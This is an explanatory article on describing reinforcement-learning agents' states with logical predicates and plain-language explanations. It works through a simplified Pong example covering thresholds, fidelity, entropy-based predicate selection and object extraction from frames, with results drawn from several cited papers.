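# Describing what a reinforcement-learning agent perceives: logical predicates and plain-language explanations

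## What a predicate description of an agent's state is

A predicate description of a reinforcement-learning agent's state is a list of statements about named objects, such as "the ball is above the paddle", each of which is true or false at a given moment. The agent is a program that learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, collects a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Many agents use a neural network to turn camera images, game screens or long vectors of sensor readings into actions. A person who reads the input numbers and the network's weights will learn almost nothing about why a paddle moved up, but a program can use those numbers to compute predicates that people can read.

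Predicate descriptions of an agent's state are usually used to explain its decisions. "The paddle moved up because the ball was above it" is an explanation in the sense that it ties an action to a description of the state. Establishing whether it is correct is harder than it looks, partly because several terms are easy to confuse. A small game with fixed numbers helps to distinguish them.

### A paddle, a ball and their coordinates

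The game is a simplified version of Pong, the Atari game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The agent moves the right paddle up or down, and the game's own program moves the left one. Positions are in pixels, with x increasing to the right and y increasing downwards, so a smaller y is higher on the screen. The centre of the agent's paddle is now at (140, 80). The ball is at (100, 60) in one frame and at (104, 63) in the next.

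The state is the full condition of the environment at one step, including where everything is, how fast it is moving, and whatever else affects what happens next. For an Atari game, Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, note that the 128 bytes of the console's memory completely determine the state. The agent receives only an observation, here a single frame, and the frame with the ball at (104, 63) doesn't show whether the ball is moving towards the agent's paddle or away from it. Comparing it with the previous frame shows that the ball moved 4 pixels to the right and 3 down. Hausknecht and Stone checked 49 Atari games from earlier work and found none in which part of the state was still hidden from a player who had the last four frames.

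In a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent with incomplete information, the observation comes from a probability distribution that depends on the state. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) writes this as ω: S → ΔO, where S is the set of states, O the set of observations and ΔO the set of probability distributions over observations. The same state can therefore produce different observations, such as a frame that shows the ball and one that doesn't.

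The policy is the learned rule that picks an action based on what the agent has observed. In this game, it could be a network that takes the last two frames and outputs "up", "down" or "stay".

A predicate is a statement about named objects that is true or false in a given state, and underneath it there is nearly always a comparison of numbers. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, give the simplest form: take one feature of the state, compare it with a limit, and return true if the feature exceeds the limit. Predicates about two objects compare a feature of one with a feature of the other. The two frames support these four, among many others:

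| Predicate | Test | Numbers | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| above(ball, paddle) | the ball's y is smaller than the paddle's y | 63 < 80 | true |
| approaching(ball, paddle) | the horizontal gap has shrunk since the last frame | 40, then 36 | true |
| descending(ball) | the ball's y has grown since the last frame | 60, then 63 | true |
| near(ball, paddle) | the centres are less than 30 pixels apart | √(36² + 17²) ≈ 39.8 | false |

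These four predicates are the vocabulary, and their values at one step are the state description. A program can also turn those values into a state description in plain language: "The ball is above the paddle, is coming down towards it, and is not yet near it."

### From numbers to truth values

The labelling function decides which predicates hold in a state. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024) defines it as L: S → 2^P, where P is the set of predicates and 2^P is the set of all its subsets. The function takes a state and returns the predicates that are true in it. With four predicates, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible subsets, and for the state described earlier, L returns {above, approaching, descending}. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), an agent walks over a grid with forests, traps and monsters. A set of classifiers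 turns each state into a vector of true and false values, one for "next to a trap", one for "in the forest", and so on.

Some definitions of the labelling function take more than one state as input. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* applies it to a state, an action and the next state, which suits predicates about change. In the paddle game, a labelling function that works from positions alone needs two successive frames for "approaching" and "descending". All these definitions take the true state as input, and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) includes the word "perfect" in its definition of the labelling function. A program that works only from the screen cannot rely on having the true state, and it will sometimes get a predicate wrong.

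Grounding is the link between a predicate and the measurements that make it true or false. "Above" is grounded in an inequality between two y-coordinates, which few people would dispute. "Near" is grounded in a distance and a limit of 30 pixels, which someone had to choose. In the same frame, the distance is 39.8 pixels, so "near" is false with a limit of 30 but would be true with a limit of 40. A reader who sees only the word cannot tell which limit was used.

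A description also discards most of the information it starts from. Suppose the ball were descending by 1 pixel per frame instead of 3. All four predicates would keep their values, and the sentence would not change. But the ball needs nine more frames to reach x = 140, and in that time the steep ball (3 pixels per frame) drops to y = 90, while the shallow one (1 pixel per frame) drops only to y = 72. The paddle is at y = 80, so a good player moves down for the steep ball and up for the shallow one. These are merged states, which differ for the policy but receive the same description. The steep ball also shows that "above" does not always mean the paddle should move up, since the ball is above the paddle and the right move is down. Terra and colleagues found the same problem in their data, where one set of predicate values went with several different actions. They dealt with it by weighting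 each condition by how often it occurred with each action.

Fidelity is how often an explanation, read as a rule, predicts the action that the policy takes. If the rule "up whenever the ball is above the paddle" agrees with the policy in 170 of 200 logged frames, its fidelity is 0.85. Terra and colleagues calculate essentially this, with the logged actions as the ground truth. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) learn logical rules from a policy's decisions and a set of user-defined predicates, and report a related quantity called "activation rate". Both measure agreement in behaviour, so a rule can score well without reflecting how the policy arrives at its actions.

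### The world, the sensors and the policy

"The ball is above the paddle" can be a claim about the world, the sensor readings, or the information the policy uses. These three claims usually agree, so people don't notice the ambiguity.

Two changes to the game are enough to make them differ. The picture now flickers, and the second frame happens to contain no ball. The opposing paddle now follows the ball's height with a delay of one frame, which puts it at y = 60. Suppose also that training has produced a policy that compares the heights of the two paddles and moves up whenever the opponent's is higher.

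In the world, above(ball, paddle) is true because the ball is at y = 63, whether or not the game draws it. The second frame shows two paddles and no ball, so a labelling function that uses only this frame should output "unknown", though a carelessly written program would output "false". The policy moves the paddle up because 60, the opponent's height, is less than 80. The explanation "the paddle moved up because the ball was above it" is correct about where the ball was, but the frame doesn't support that claim, and the explanation gives the wrong reason for the policy's action.

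The mistake would barely lower fidelity, because with the ball at 63 and the opponent at 60, the rule about the ball and the rule about the opponent predict different actions only when the agent's paddle is at y = 61, 62 or 63.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that list the objects in a game, compute relations between them such as distance and speed, and choose an action with a decision tree over those relations. The tree for Pong relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and mostly ignored the ball. The game's program makes the opponent follow the ball's height with a small delay, so the two heights have a correlation above 99%. To test whether agents depended on the opponent's position, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The scores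 of their own agents and of ordinary image-based agents fell to about the level of random play. When they removed the opponent from the objects their agents could use, the resulting agents could play with the opponent visible or hidden.

Delfosse and colleagues say training favoured the opponent's paddle because the ball flickers, which makes the paddle the more reliable cue. This is plausible for agents that learn from the screen, but less obviously so for their own agents, which took object positions from the console's memory. The finding does not depend on this explanation.

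Each reading calls for different evidence. Researchers can check a claim about the world against the game's memory, and a claim about the sensors against the frames. To check a claim about the policy, they have to change what the policy receives and see whether the action changes, or build the agent so that the predicates or relations are its only input.

### Origins and neighbours

Predicates came to this work from automated planning. Since STRIPS, a 1971 planning program, planners have described a state by the predicates that hold in it, and an action by the predicates it requires and the ones it changes. The planner's designer supplies the predicates, and the program takes them as true. A learned agent has only measurements, so something has to connect those measurements to predicates. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* introduces the labelling function as the link between the low-level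 process in which an agent learns and the high-level planning domain. In 2017 Hayes and Shah, in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, used predicates to let robots answer human co-workers' questions about the robots' policies. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) credits them with the first method to explain a learned policy in language that people understand. Later work also explains agents with predicates, but by different methods. In *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), for example, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues treat each combination of predicate values as a node in a graph, and estimate from recorded behaviour which action the agent takes there and which node it reaches next.

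Predicate descriptions are a small part of research on explainable reinforcement learning. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain: a whole policy, a sequence of steps, or a single action. Thirty-two works explain single actions with heat maps, which colour the image pixels that most influence a decision. Thirteen summarise a policy with sample trajectories, which are selected stretches of the agent's behaviour. Decision trees are more common as explanations of whole policies. The tree is the policy in 10 works and imitates one in 17. Saulières places Hayes and Shah among eight works that group states into clusters a person can describe, four of which use natural language for the description. These categories overlap, since some of the trees have predicates at their nodes.

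Predicates can express relations between objects, which heat maps cannot. In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues found that heat maps of ordinary agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like a sensible basis for play until the opponent disappeared. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) found a different pattern in another strong Pong agent. As the ball approached, the map covered little besides the agent's own paddle, and after a winning shot it centred on the ball. These were different agents, so the maps need not conflict. But a heat map only marks places on the screen, while a predicate can state how they are related, as in "the opponent's paddle is higher than mine". A sample trajectory has a similar gap, because it shows the paddle rising but not why.

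The drawback is that somebody has to decide in advance which relations to name. If the paddle game's vocabulary has no predicate for the opponent, its descriptions can't reveal a policy that follows the opponent. But a longer list isn't always better. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* argues that on larger problems the list of predicates grows until the explanation stops making sense. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe the underlying conflict between reliability, whether an explanation is correct about the agent's behaviour, and interpretability, whether its reader can use it.

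The work starts with choosing the predicates and their limits. A program then computes positions and motion from the frames. It will sometimes miss the ball or misplace it, so the description has to allow for error. The next steps are to explain an action in these terms, check the explanation against the policy, and word it for a person to read. A badly chosen limit or a missed ball affects every later step.

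## Choosing the predicates and their thresholds

The paddle game's four predicates reflect one person's guess about what matters in Pong. Someone else might have left out "descending" and added "the opponent's paddle is higher than the agent's", and the same policy would then get different explanations.

### Kinds of predicate

Hayes and Shah use three kinds of predicate. General spatial relations, such as above(ball, paddle), can hold between any two objects and can be reused across tasks. Facts about the robot describe its condition, such as whether it is holding a part. Facts about the domain apply only to a particular task, such as whether a pot of soup has finished cooking. In an example that Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues take from Hayes and Shah, a robot moves north when it is south of a delivery area and has the part. This condition combines a spatial relation with a fact about the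 robot.

Control problems also need predicates about motion. In CartPole, a standard test, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. It observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (2024) lists 14 statements for describing these four numbers. The pole can be falling left or right, stabilising left or right, or standing up. The cart can be moving left or right, stuck on the left or right, and far left, left, near the middle, right or far right. "Falling" and "stabilising" presumably both describe a leaning pole but differ in which way it is turning, so a program needs both the angle and the angular velocity to tell them apart.

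The same paper reports a test of an agent that chose its actions using only these 14 predicates. At each step, the agent looked up the current combination of predicates in a record of the original agent's behaviour and picked among the actions recorded there. It succeeded in 78.16% of attempts, against 78.65% for the original. But the two agents' cart movements correlated only weakly, at 0.26, so the predicates were not enough to reproduce how the original agent moved.

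Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues recommend a set of predicates small enough that new observations usually match a state description already in the log. The predicates should use terms the reader knows and be able to express the goals people want to ask about. They also advise keeping the raw observations, because answering a later question may require a predicate that nobody thought of at the start.

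### Setting the threshold

An expert can set a threshold from knowledge of the task, such as 30 pixels for "near". A program can instead use the median of the logged values, so that half of them fall on each side. It can also train a decision tree to predict the action from the feature and use the value where the tree splits.

Suppose the paddle game's log has ten frames. The policy moves the paddle when the ball is 12, 18 or 25 pixels away, and keeps it still when the ball is 36, 38, 40, 41, 43, 60 or 90 pixels away. A threshold at the median, 39 pixels, separates the frames at 38 and 40, although the policy keeps the paddle still in both, and groups the frames at 36 and 38 with those in which the paddle moves. Terra and colleagues warn about this problem, which arises whenever many similar states lie close to the median.

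A tree tries the possible limits and keeps the one that gives the purest groups. A common measure is Gini impurity, 1 − Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of frames in a group with action i. The undivided log has an impurity of 1 − 0.3² − 0.7² = 0.42. Splitting at the median gives one group with three moves and two stays (0.48) and one with five stays (0), for an average of 0.24. Splitting at 30.5 pixels, halfway between 25 and 36, lowers the average to 0.

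Terra and colleagues train one such tree for each feature. In the paddle game, a tree trained only on the ball's y cannot give a sensible threshold for "above", because a ball at y = 63 is above a paddle at y = 80 but below one at y = 50. The designer first has to supply the difference between the two heights as a feature.

They tested the method on trained agents in four environments. Three came from Gymnasium, a public library of test problems: CartPole, LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) and MountainCar (getting an underpowered car up a hill). The fourth was a simulator of mobile-phone antennas, with seven base stations and 10,000 users, in which the agent tilts each antenna up or down by one degree or leaves it alone. They logged at least 10,000 steps in each environment, used a clustering program to summarise the states in which the agent took each action, and turned the summaries into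 rules. The table shows how well the rules predicted the logged actions. F1 combines how often a predicted action is right with the share of the policy's uses of that action that the rules predict.

| Environment | Accuracy with median (%) | Accuracy with tree (%) | F1 with median (%) | F1 with tree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 72.4 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 72.7 |
| LunarLander | 33.8 | 49.0 | 22.3 | 35.5 |
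| MountainCar | 68.3 | 81.8 | 48.0 | 59.9 |
| Antenna tilt | 67.1 | 78.2 | 49.0 | 55.8 |

The tree thresholds did better than the median in every environment, though only barely in CartPole. The comparison favours them somewhat, because the trees learned from the same logged actions that later served as the ground truth, while the median ignores actions. With so few thresholds and so many steps, overfitting probably explains little of the gap. The comparison leaves out expert thresholds, so it can't show whether an expert's knowledge would have helped or hurt.

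### How many levels to use

A single threshold divides a feature into low and high. More thresholds allow levels such as "very low", "low" and "medium", each a true-or-false predicate, and exactly one of them holds at a time. Terra and colleagues varied the number of levels from two to seven, using tree thresholds, and averaged the results over the four environments.

| Levels per feature | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) | Conditions in the explanation | Conditions shared by several actions | States that match no condition (%) |
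|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.7 | 59.1 | 14.8 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 78.5 | 70.4 | 15.7 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 76.8 | 69.9 | 17.6 | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 80.2 | 75.1 | 20.3 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 79.8 | 75.1 | 21.3 | 0.6 | 5.5 |
| 7 | 79.4 | 74.3 | 20.6 | 0.3 | 6.7 |

Going from two levels to three raised F1 by 11 points and added about one condition to the explanation. Going from three to five raised F1 by another 5 points and added nearly five conditions. Fidelity did not improve beyond five levels. The antenna simulator has five features, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible descriptions at two levels and 7⁵ = 16,807 at seven. Many of the 16,807 will be rare in the log or missing from it, which is consistent with the rising share of states that match no condition.

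MountainCar gained more than the average. Its F1 rose from 60.9 at two levels to 86.9 at five, while the explanation doubled from about 8 conditions to 16. Five levels also gave the best score when Terra and colleagues used the rules to control the car. With six levels, the rules predicted the agent's actions almost as well but controlled the car noticeably worse.

### Adjusting thresholds afterwards

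The trees set the thresholds before anyone has seen the resulting explanations, so Terra and colleagues propose two ways to adjust the thresholds afterwards.

The first reduces the number of duplicates, which are conditions that appear in the explanations of more than one action. For example, "the ball is above the paddle" is a duplicate if it appears in the explanations of both "up" and "down". For each duplicate, the program collects the logged states that satisfy it and trains a new tree to separate them by action. It then tries each of the new tree's split values in place of the nearest existing threshold. It keeps changes that raise F1 for the next round and finally returns the thresholds that gave the fewest duplicates.

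The second procedure optimizes F1 directly. It adjusts one limit at a time, trying a lower and a higher value and keeping whichever gives the best F1. It first tries values halfway between the current limit and the ends of the affected range.

| Setting | Measure | No adjustment | Fewer duplicates | Higher F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All environments, 6 levels | Duplicates | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
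| | F1 (%) | 75.09 | 75.09 | 76.18 |
| | Conditions | 21.32 | 20.62 | 22.30 |
| MountainCar, 5 levels | Duplicates | 1.90 | 0.90 | 3.50 |
| | F1 (%) | 86.95 | 87.68 | 88.90 |
| | Conditions | 15.70 | 15.60 | 18.70 |

Raising F1 made the explanations longer and more contradictory. In MountainCar, raising it by two points added three conditions and nearly doubled the number of duplicates. Removing duplicates did not lower F1, but across the environments the rules earned less reward when they controlled the agent (−35.56, against −31.70 without adjustment). Both procedures also have to rebuild and rescore the explanations for every limit they try.

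The antenna results give another reason not to choose thresholds by F1 alone. Rules with six levels and the F1 adjustment predicted the agent's actions with an F1 of 70.7 and scored 5.05 points per step, out of a maximum of 10. Rules with two levels, median thresholds and fewer duplicates had a lower F1, 59.3, but scored 5.44, close to the original agent's 5.54.

### Thresholds that people can name

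A threshold that predicts actions well may not match any word that people use. Terra and colleagues give the example of an expert who calls an antenna's signal quality high when it is above 13 decibels. If many states around 13 decibels led to different actions, a threshold of 10 might separate the actions better. But the simulator rewards signal quality only above 13 decibels. With the threshold at 10, "signal quality is high" would include states that earn no reward for it, which would mislead an engineer about what the agent had achieved.

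Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues make the same objection to earlier work on policy graphs that took its predicates from decision trees. A tree can separate "sugar_high" from "sugar_low" at an arbitrary threshold. The feature itself may also have no name. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), which explains agents in Atari games, acknowledges that the features it extracts from the screen lack explicit meaning. A threshold on such a feature could predict every action without helping the reader picture what the agent perceives.

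The conflict is often milder than this suggests, because a range of limits may fit the data equally well. In the ten-frame log, any limit between 25 and 36 pixels separates the actions perfectly, so an expert can choose 30 without losing accuracy. If the limit that matches a familiar word predicts worse, the designer can score both limits on the log and decide whether using the word justifies the lost accuracy. Putting the number in the sentence ("the ball is within 30 pixels") also helps if readers have a feel for the unit.

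### Finding a missing predicate

No threshold will help if the vocabulary lacks a statement that the policy depends on. The steep and shallow balls, for example, had the same description but required opposite moves. One sign of this problem in the log is that the policy takes different actions under the same description.

Suppose 100 frames have the description {above, approaching, descending}, and the policy moved down in 60 of them and up in 40. The uncertainty about the action, in bits, is H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), where p(a) is the share of frames with action a. It is 0 when the action is always the same and 1 when two actions each occur in half the frames.

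We can add the predicate "the ball's path ends below the paddle". A program computes it by extending the ball's motion in a straight line to x = 140. The predicate is true for the steep ball and false for the shallow one.

| Frames | Down | Up | Calculation | Uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 60 | 40 | −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 | 0.97 |
| Path ends below the paddle | 58 | 2 | −(58/60) log₂ (58/60) − (2/60) log₂ (2/60) | 0.21 |
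| Path does not end below it | 2 | 38 | −(2/40) log₂ (2/40) − (38/40) log₂ (38/40) | 0.29 |
| Average after the split | | | 0.6 × 0.21 + 0.4 × 0.29 | 0.24 |

The new predicate removes about three quarters of the uncertainty. A rule that predicts the more common action in each group would now be right in 96 frames instead of 60. The four exceptions might come from another missing predicate, an error in the ball's position, or randomness in the policy.

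Adding a predicate can never raise this average on the frames used to calculate it, so a small drop proves little. With 100 frames, even a predicate assigned by coin flip would lower it by about 0.007 bits on average. A drop of 0.73 bits is far larger, but with ten frames per description, or dozens of candidate predicates, the calculation is worth repeating on new frames. Even a large drop doesn't prove that the policy computes the ball's path, since anything that correlates with the path would produce a similar drop.

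Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use the same formula for policy graphs and average it over all state descriptions, weighted by how often each occurs. They give an example in which it favours the wrong predicate. An agent at a traffic light is rewarded for going up on green and penalised for going up on red. It goes up on green, always goes left on yellow, and picks at random between left, right and down on red. The light is yellow 50% of the time, red 45% and green 5%. Suppose the vocabulary has room for only one predicate, either "the light is green" or "the light is red".

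With these frequencies, "green" leaves an average uncertainty of 1.15 bits and "red" leaves 0.95. (Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues report 0.89 and 0.71, which don't match these frequencies, but the order is the same.) "Red" therefore scores better, because it isolates the agent's random choices. But "red" doesn't distinguish green from yellow, and an agent rebuilt from that description would go up on only one green light in eleven. Green is the state in which going up earns a reward, but it is so rare that it has little effect on the average.

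*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes that a vocabulary should merge two states only if every action has nearly the same value in both. An action's value is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and then plays optimally. At the traffic light, neither predicate would meet this criterion, because going up has a different value under each colour. The steep and shallow balls would also have to be kept separate, even for a policy that moved down for both, since moving down leads to a hit in one case and possibly a miss in the other. Applying the criterion requires an estimate of each action's value, which a log of actions doesn't contain. The criterion also identifies the distinctions a good player should make, which a flawed policy may not make.

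### Predicates about other agents

In the paddle game, a vocabulary that leaves out the opponent can hide the true reason for a move. *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* studies a cooperative version of this problem in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it. The paper describes each state with ten terms: what the agent is holding, what its partner is holding, the state of the pot, the next move towards each of six kinds of object, and the direction in which the partner is standing. Each term has four to eight possible values, so there are 5 × 5 × 4 × 6⁶ × 8 = 37,324,800 possible descriptions.

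The experiment compared four vocabularies with different amounts of information about the partner, in five kitchen layouts. For each combination of vocabulary and layout, the researchers recorded 1,500 episodes of the original agent, built a substitute that acted only on the recorded descriptions, and ran it on 500 new episodes. In most layouts the substitutes did well without predicates about the partner, although including the partner's direction often improved their scores. They needed the direction in a layout where a counter divides the kitchen and one cook has to pass onions and dishes to the other. These results are more limited than the claim in the paper's abstract that predicates about the other agent are "crucial" when a task requires cooperation.

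Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues later reported figures for an agent trained to work with an imitation of a human player on the same layout, which they call Random 0. The pair's original score was 107.99.

| Vocabulary | Uncertainty about the action (bits) | Change in score with the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| No partner predicates | 1.70 | −107.99 |
| With what the partner holds | 1.57 | −107.99 |
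| With where the partner is | 1.65 | +0.61 |
| With both | 1.49 | +8.61 |

Without the partner's location, the substitute earned nothing. (The paper's formula subtracts the scores in the opposite order, but a difference equal to the entire original score makes sense only as a loss.) Knowing what the partner was holding reduced the uncertainty more than knowing where the partner was, but only the location restored the score. This is the traffic-light problem in a trained agent, where the predicate that best predicts the average action isn't the one the agent needs to succeed.

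The substitute for one of two agents trained together in the same layout lost only about 20 of 395 points without partner predicates, and adding both partner predicates didn't reduce the loss. So whether an agent's substitute needs these predicates depends on the agent as well as the kitchen. As a check, an agent that chose randomly among six actions should have an uncertainty of log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits, and its measured uncertainty stayed between 2.57 and 2.58 bits with every vocabulary.

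### Asking people for the missing predicate

These measures can show that a description is incomplete, but somebody still has to think of the missing statement. *Bridging the Gap* (2020) explains an agent's decisions using predicates that a user supplies, and its search can detect when there are too few to explain a decision. The paper notes that users who are asked for more may offer predicates unrelated to the decision.

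A narrower question is easier to answer. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) suggests showing the user pairs of states and asking what is present in one and absent in the other. In the paddle game, a program could show clips of the steep ball and the shallow ball side by side. A viewer would probably say that one ball is going to pass below the paddle, which is the missing predicate. The book also suggests using a heat map to mark the part of the picture that matters to the decision.

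A vocabulary can also be incomplete without anybody noticing. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021) warns that a program that needs a new term may instead settle on a wrong hypothesis in the terms it already has. In Pong, a policy may be following the opponent, but "the ball is above the paddle" predicts its actions so well that nothing would prompt a search for another predicate. The paper also raises the possibility that an agent far better than people at a task relies on distinctions for which people have no word. The program would then have to teach the user a new term.

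Corrections in ordinary language can supply both the predicate and its test. *INTERPRET* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that learns predicates from the comments of a person watching it work. Suppose the robot proposes to pick up a coaster and the person replies that the coaster is too large to grasp. The language model GPT-4 first extracts a new predicate, graspable(object), and records that it is false for the coaster. It then writes a short Python function that computes the predicate from the object's measured position and size. Finally, it checks the functions against everything the person has said and rewrites any that are inconsistent with it.

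The third step can change the robot's definition of a word. In one of their examples, the function for "on" required the upper block to lie entirely within the width of the lower one, so it returned false for a red block that the person's feedback implied was on a blue one. GPT-4 then rewrote the test so that the two blocks only had to overlap. A comment on the paddle game could move a threshold in the same way. If a viewer says that the ball is near when it is 39.8 pixels away, the limit of 30 must rise above 39.8. But one comment doesn't determine whether the limit should be 40 or 60. The program also needs an example of a ball that is not near to set an upper bound.

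Han and colleagues trained the robot on ten simple tasks in each of three simulated kitchens. Each run took between 17 and 55 comments, whereas they say earlier methods needed at least 500 labelled examples per predicate. The hardest test tasks combined new objects with new goals. With the learned predicates, a planning program solved 73% of these tasks in simulation and 40% in the real world. In the table-setting kitchen, it solved an average of 37%, with wide variation between runs, but it solved all of them when the robot started with predicates from a simpler kitchen. The predicates describe what the robot can do and when it has reached a goal, so a vocabulary learned this way is a good source of statements about the world. They may not explain why a separately trained policy acts as it does, and the calculation with 100 frames is one way to begin checking.

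### Predicates proposed by language models

More recent systems prompt a language model for predicates without waiting for a correction. In *ExoPredicator* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a few demonstrations of a task and proposes candidate predicates. Its instructions are to propose a small set of essential predicates and not to combine them with "and", "or" or "not". A program then selects the subset that lets a planner find plans similar to the successful demonstrations with the least computation.

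*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) uses a neural network to test whether a predicate is true. The language model proposes a predicate and its effects, meaning which actions should make it true or false. The network then learns to recognise the predicate from recorded changes in the environment, and the training results guide the language model's next proposals. Such a test can handle cluttered scenes where a simple threshold would fail, but it has no single number that a reader can inspect.

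A program can invent predicates without a language model. The one in *Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention* (2026) creates them as an agent acts, to keep its rules about what happens next compact. It builds them from basic predicates that people write by hand, and a person or a language model would have to name the new predicates before they could be used in a sentence.

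All three systems select predicates for planning or predicting the environment. To explain an existing policy, a designer could still use the language model to generate candidates but change the test for selecting them. For Pong, the model might generate "the ball's path ends below the paddle" and "the agent is winning". On the 100 frames, the first would reduce the uncertainty from 0.97 to 0.24 bits, and the second would probably leave it almost unchanged.

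*GRAIL* (2026) trains the predicates and the policy together in the Atari games Kangaroo, Seaquest and Skiing. A language model writes a rough function for each spatial relation. During training, the agent adjusts its own version of each relation to earn more reward, and a penalty discourages it from drifting too far from the language model's version. The penalty is there because the version that earns the most reward may differ from the relation's ordinary meaning. If "near" helps the score most when it covers only balls the paddle can still reach, training will push it towards that meaning while its name stays the same. The resulting agents matched or outperformed both an ordinary neural network and an earlier system with handwritten relations. The paper's evidence that the relations kept their ordinary meaning is a qualitative analysis of what the agents learned.

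## Computing object positions and motion from raw observations

To test whether the ball's path ends below the paddle, a program needs the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. The screen supplies only coloured pixels, so the program has to find the objects, recognise them again in the next frame, measure their positions and velocities, and then compare the numbers. The designer makes a choice at every step, and the finished sentence does not show these choices.

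### From two frames to a state description

Pong's objects are easy to find because each has a fixed colour. In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) built a filter that draws a box around the pixels of a given colour. The opponent's paddle and the scores are the same orange, so the filter also uses the region of the screen where the paddle can move. Suppose the filter finds the ball in columns 103 to 105 and rows 62 to 64, and the agent's paddle in columns 139 to 141 and rows 76 to 84. The centres of the two boxes are then (104, 63) and (140, 80).

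Somebody also has to decide what counts as an object. OCAtari lists small things the player can interact with, such as balls and paddles, and treats walls as background. This matters little in Pong but more in other games. *Frog Soup* (2025), in which language models play Frogger from OCAtari's object lists, notes that the lists omit the five home bases the frog has to reach and the boundary between the road and the river. A program could not compute "the frog is in the river" from such a list until someone added the river's coordinates.

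The program next matches the objects in the second frame with those in the first. Colour is enough to identify a single ball, but matching several identical objects requires a rule, such as pairing each object with the nearest one in the next frame. That rule is reliable only while the objects move much less per frame than the distance between them.

Velocity is the change in position divided by the number of frames elapsed. The ball went from (100, 60) to (104, 63) in one frame, so its velocity is (+4, +3) pixels per frame. The division matters when the ball flickers. If the program detected the ball at (96, 57), missed it in the next frame and detected it again at (104, 63), the change is (+8, +6) over two frames, so the velocity is still (+4, +3). A program that ignored the missing frame would calculate twice the speed and predict that the ball would arrive in half the time. Measuring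 over more frames also reduces the effect of small position errors, but it can hide a bounce. A ball that hits a wall halfway through the measurement can appear to have no vertical speed.

With a position and a velocity, the program can extend the ball's path to the paddle's column.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's velocity | (104 − 100, 63 − 60) / 1 | (+4, +3) |
| Frames until the ball reaches x = 140 | (140 − 104) / 4 | 9 |
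| Ball's height on arrival | 63 + 9 × 3 | y = 90 |
| Height relative to the paddle | 90 − 80 | 10 pixels below |

The state description is now {above, approaching, descending, path ends below the paddle}, and "near" is false. This is the steep ball again, so moving down is right, although it looks wrong from the positions alone. If the paddle stayed where it is, the ball would still be above it in five frames, at y = 78, but below its centre one frame later, at y = 81.

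If the ball's horizontal velocity is zero, it never reaches the paddle's column, and if the velocity is negative, the formula gives an arrival time in the past. The program should check for both cases and treat the predicate as not applicable. The calculation also assumes a straight path, without bounces off walls. If the lower wall were at y = 85, the ball would bounce and arrive at y = 2 × 85 − 90 = 80, level with the paddle. OCAtari's object list leaves out walls, so the designer would have to supply their positions separately.

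### Whose left, how near, and what to do about hidden objects

"The ball is on the left" has at least three meanings in this frame. It could mean the left half of the screen, which is false here because an Atari screen is 160 pixels wide and the ball is at x = 104. It could mean left of the agent's paddle, which is true because the paddle is at x = 140. It could also mean the paddle's own left, if we imagine the game as a table seen from above with the paddle facing its opponent. That side is towards the bottom of the screen, so the ball is now on the paddle's right and will arrive on its left.

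A program can compute this last version from the direction the agent faces. Let h = (hₓ, h_y) be that direction and d = (dₓ, d_y) the displacement from the agent to the object. With y increasing downwards, the object is on the agent's left if hₓd_y − h_ydₓ is negative and on its right if it is positive. The paddle faces left, so h = (−1, 0). The ball's displacement is now (−36, −17), which gives +17, so the ball is on the paddle's right. When the ball arrives, its displacement will be (0, +10), which gives −10, so it will be on the paddle's left.

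For the paddle game, the screen's left and right are the obvious choice, because everyone looks at the same screen. When a robot faces a co-worker, its left is the co-worker's right, so it is safest to state the reference point, as in "on your left". "Above" can also mislead in a camera image, because a cup at the back of a table appears higher in the picture than a cup at the front, although both stand at the same height.

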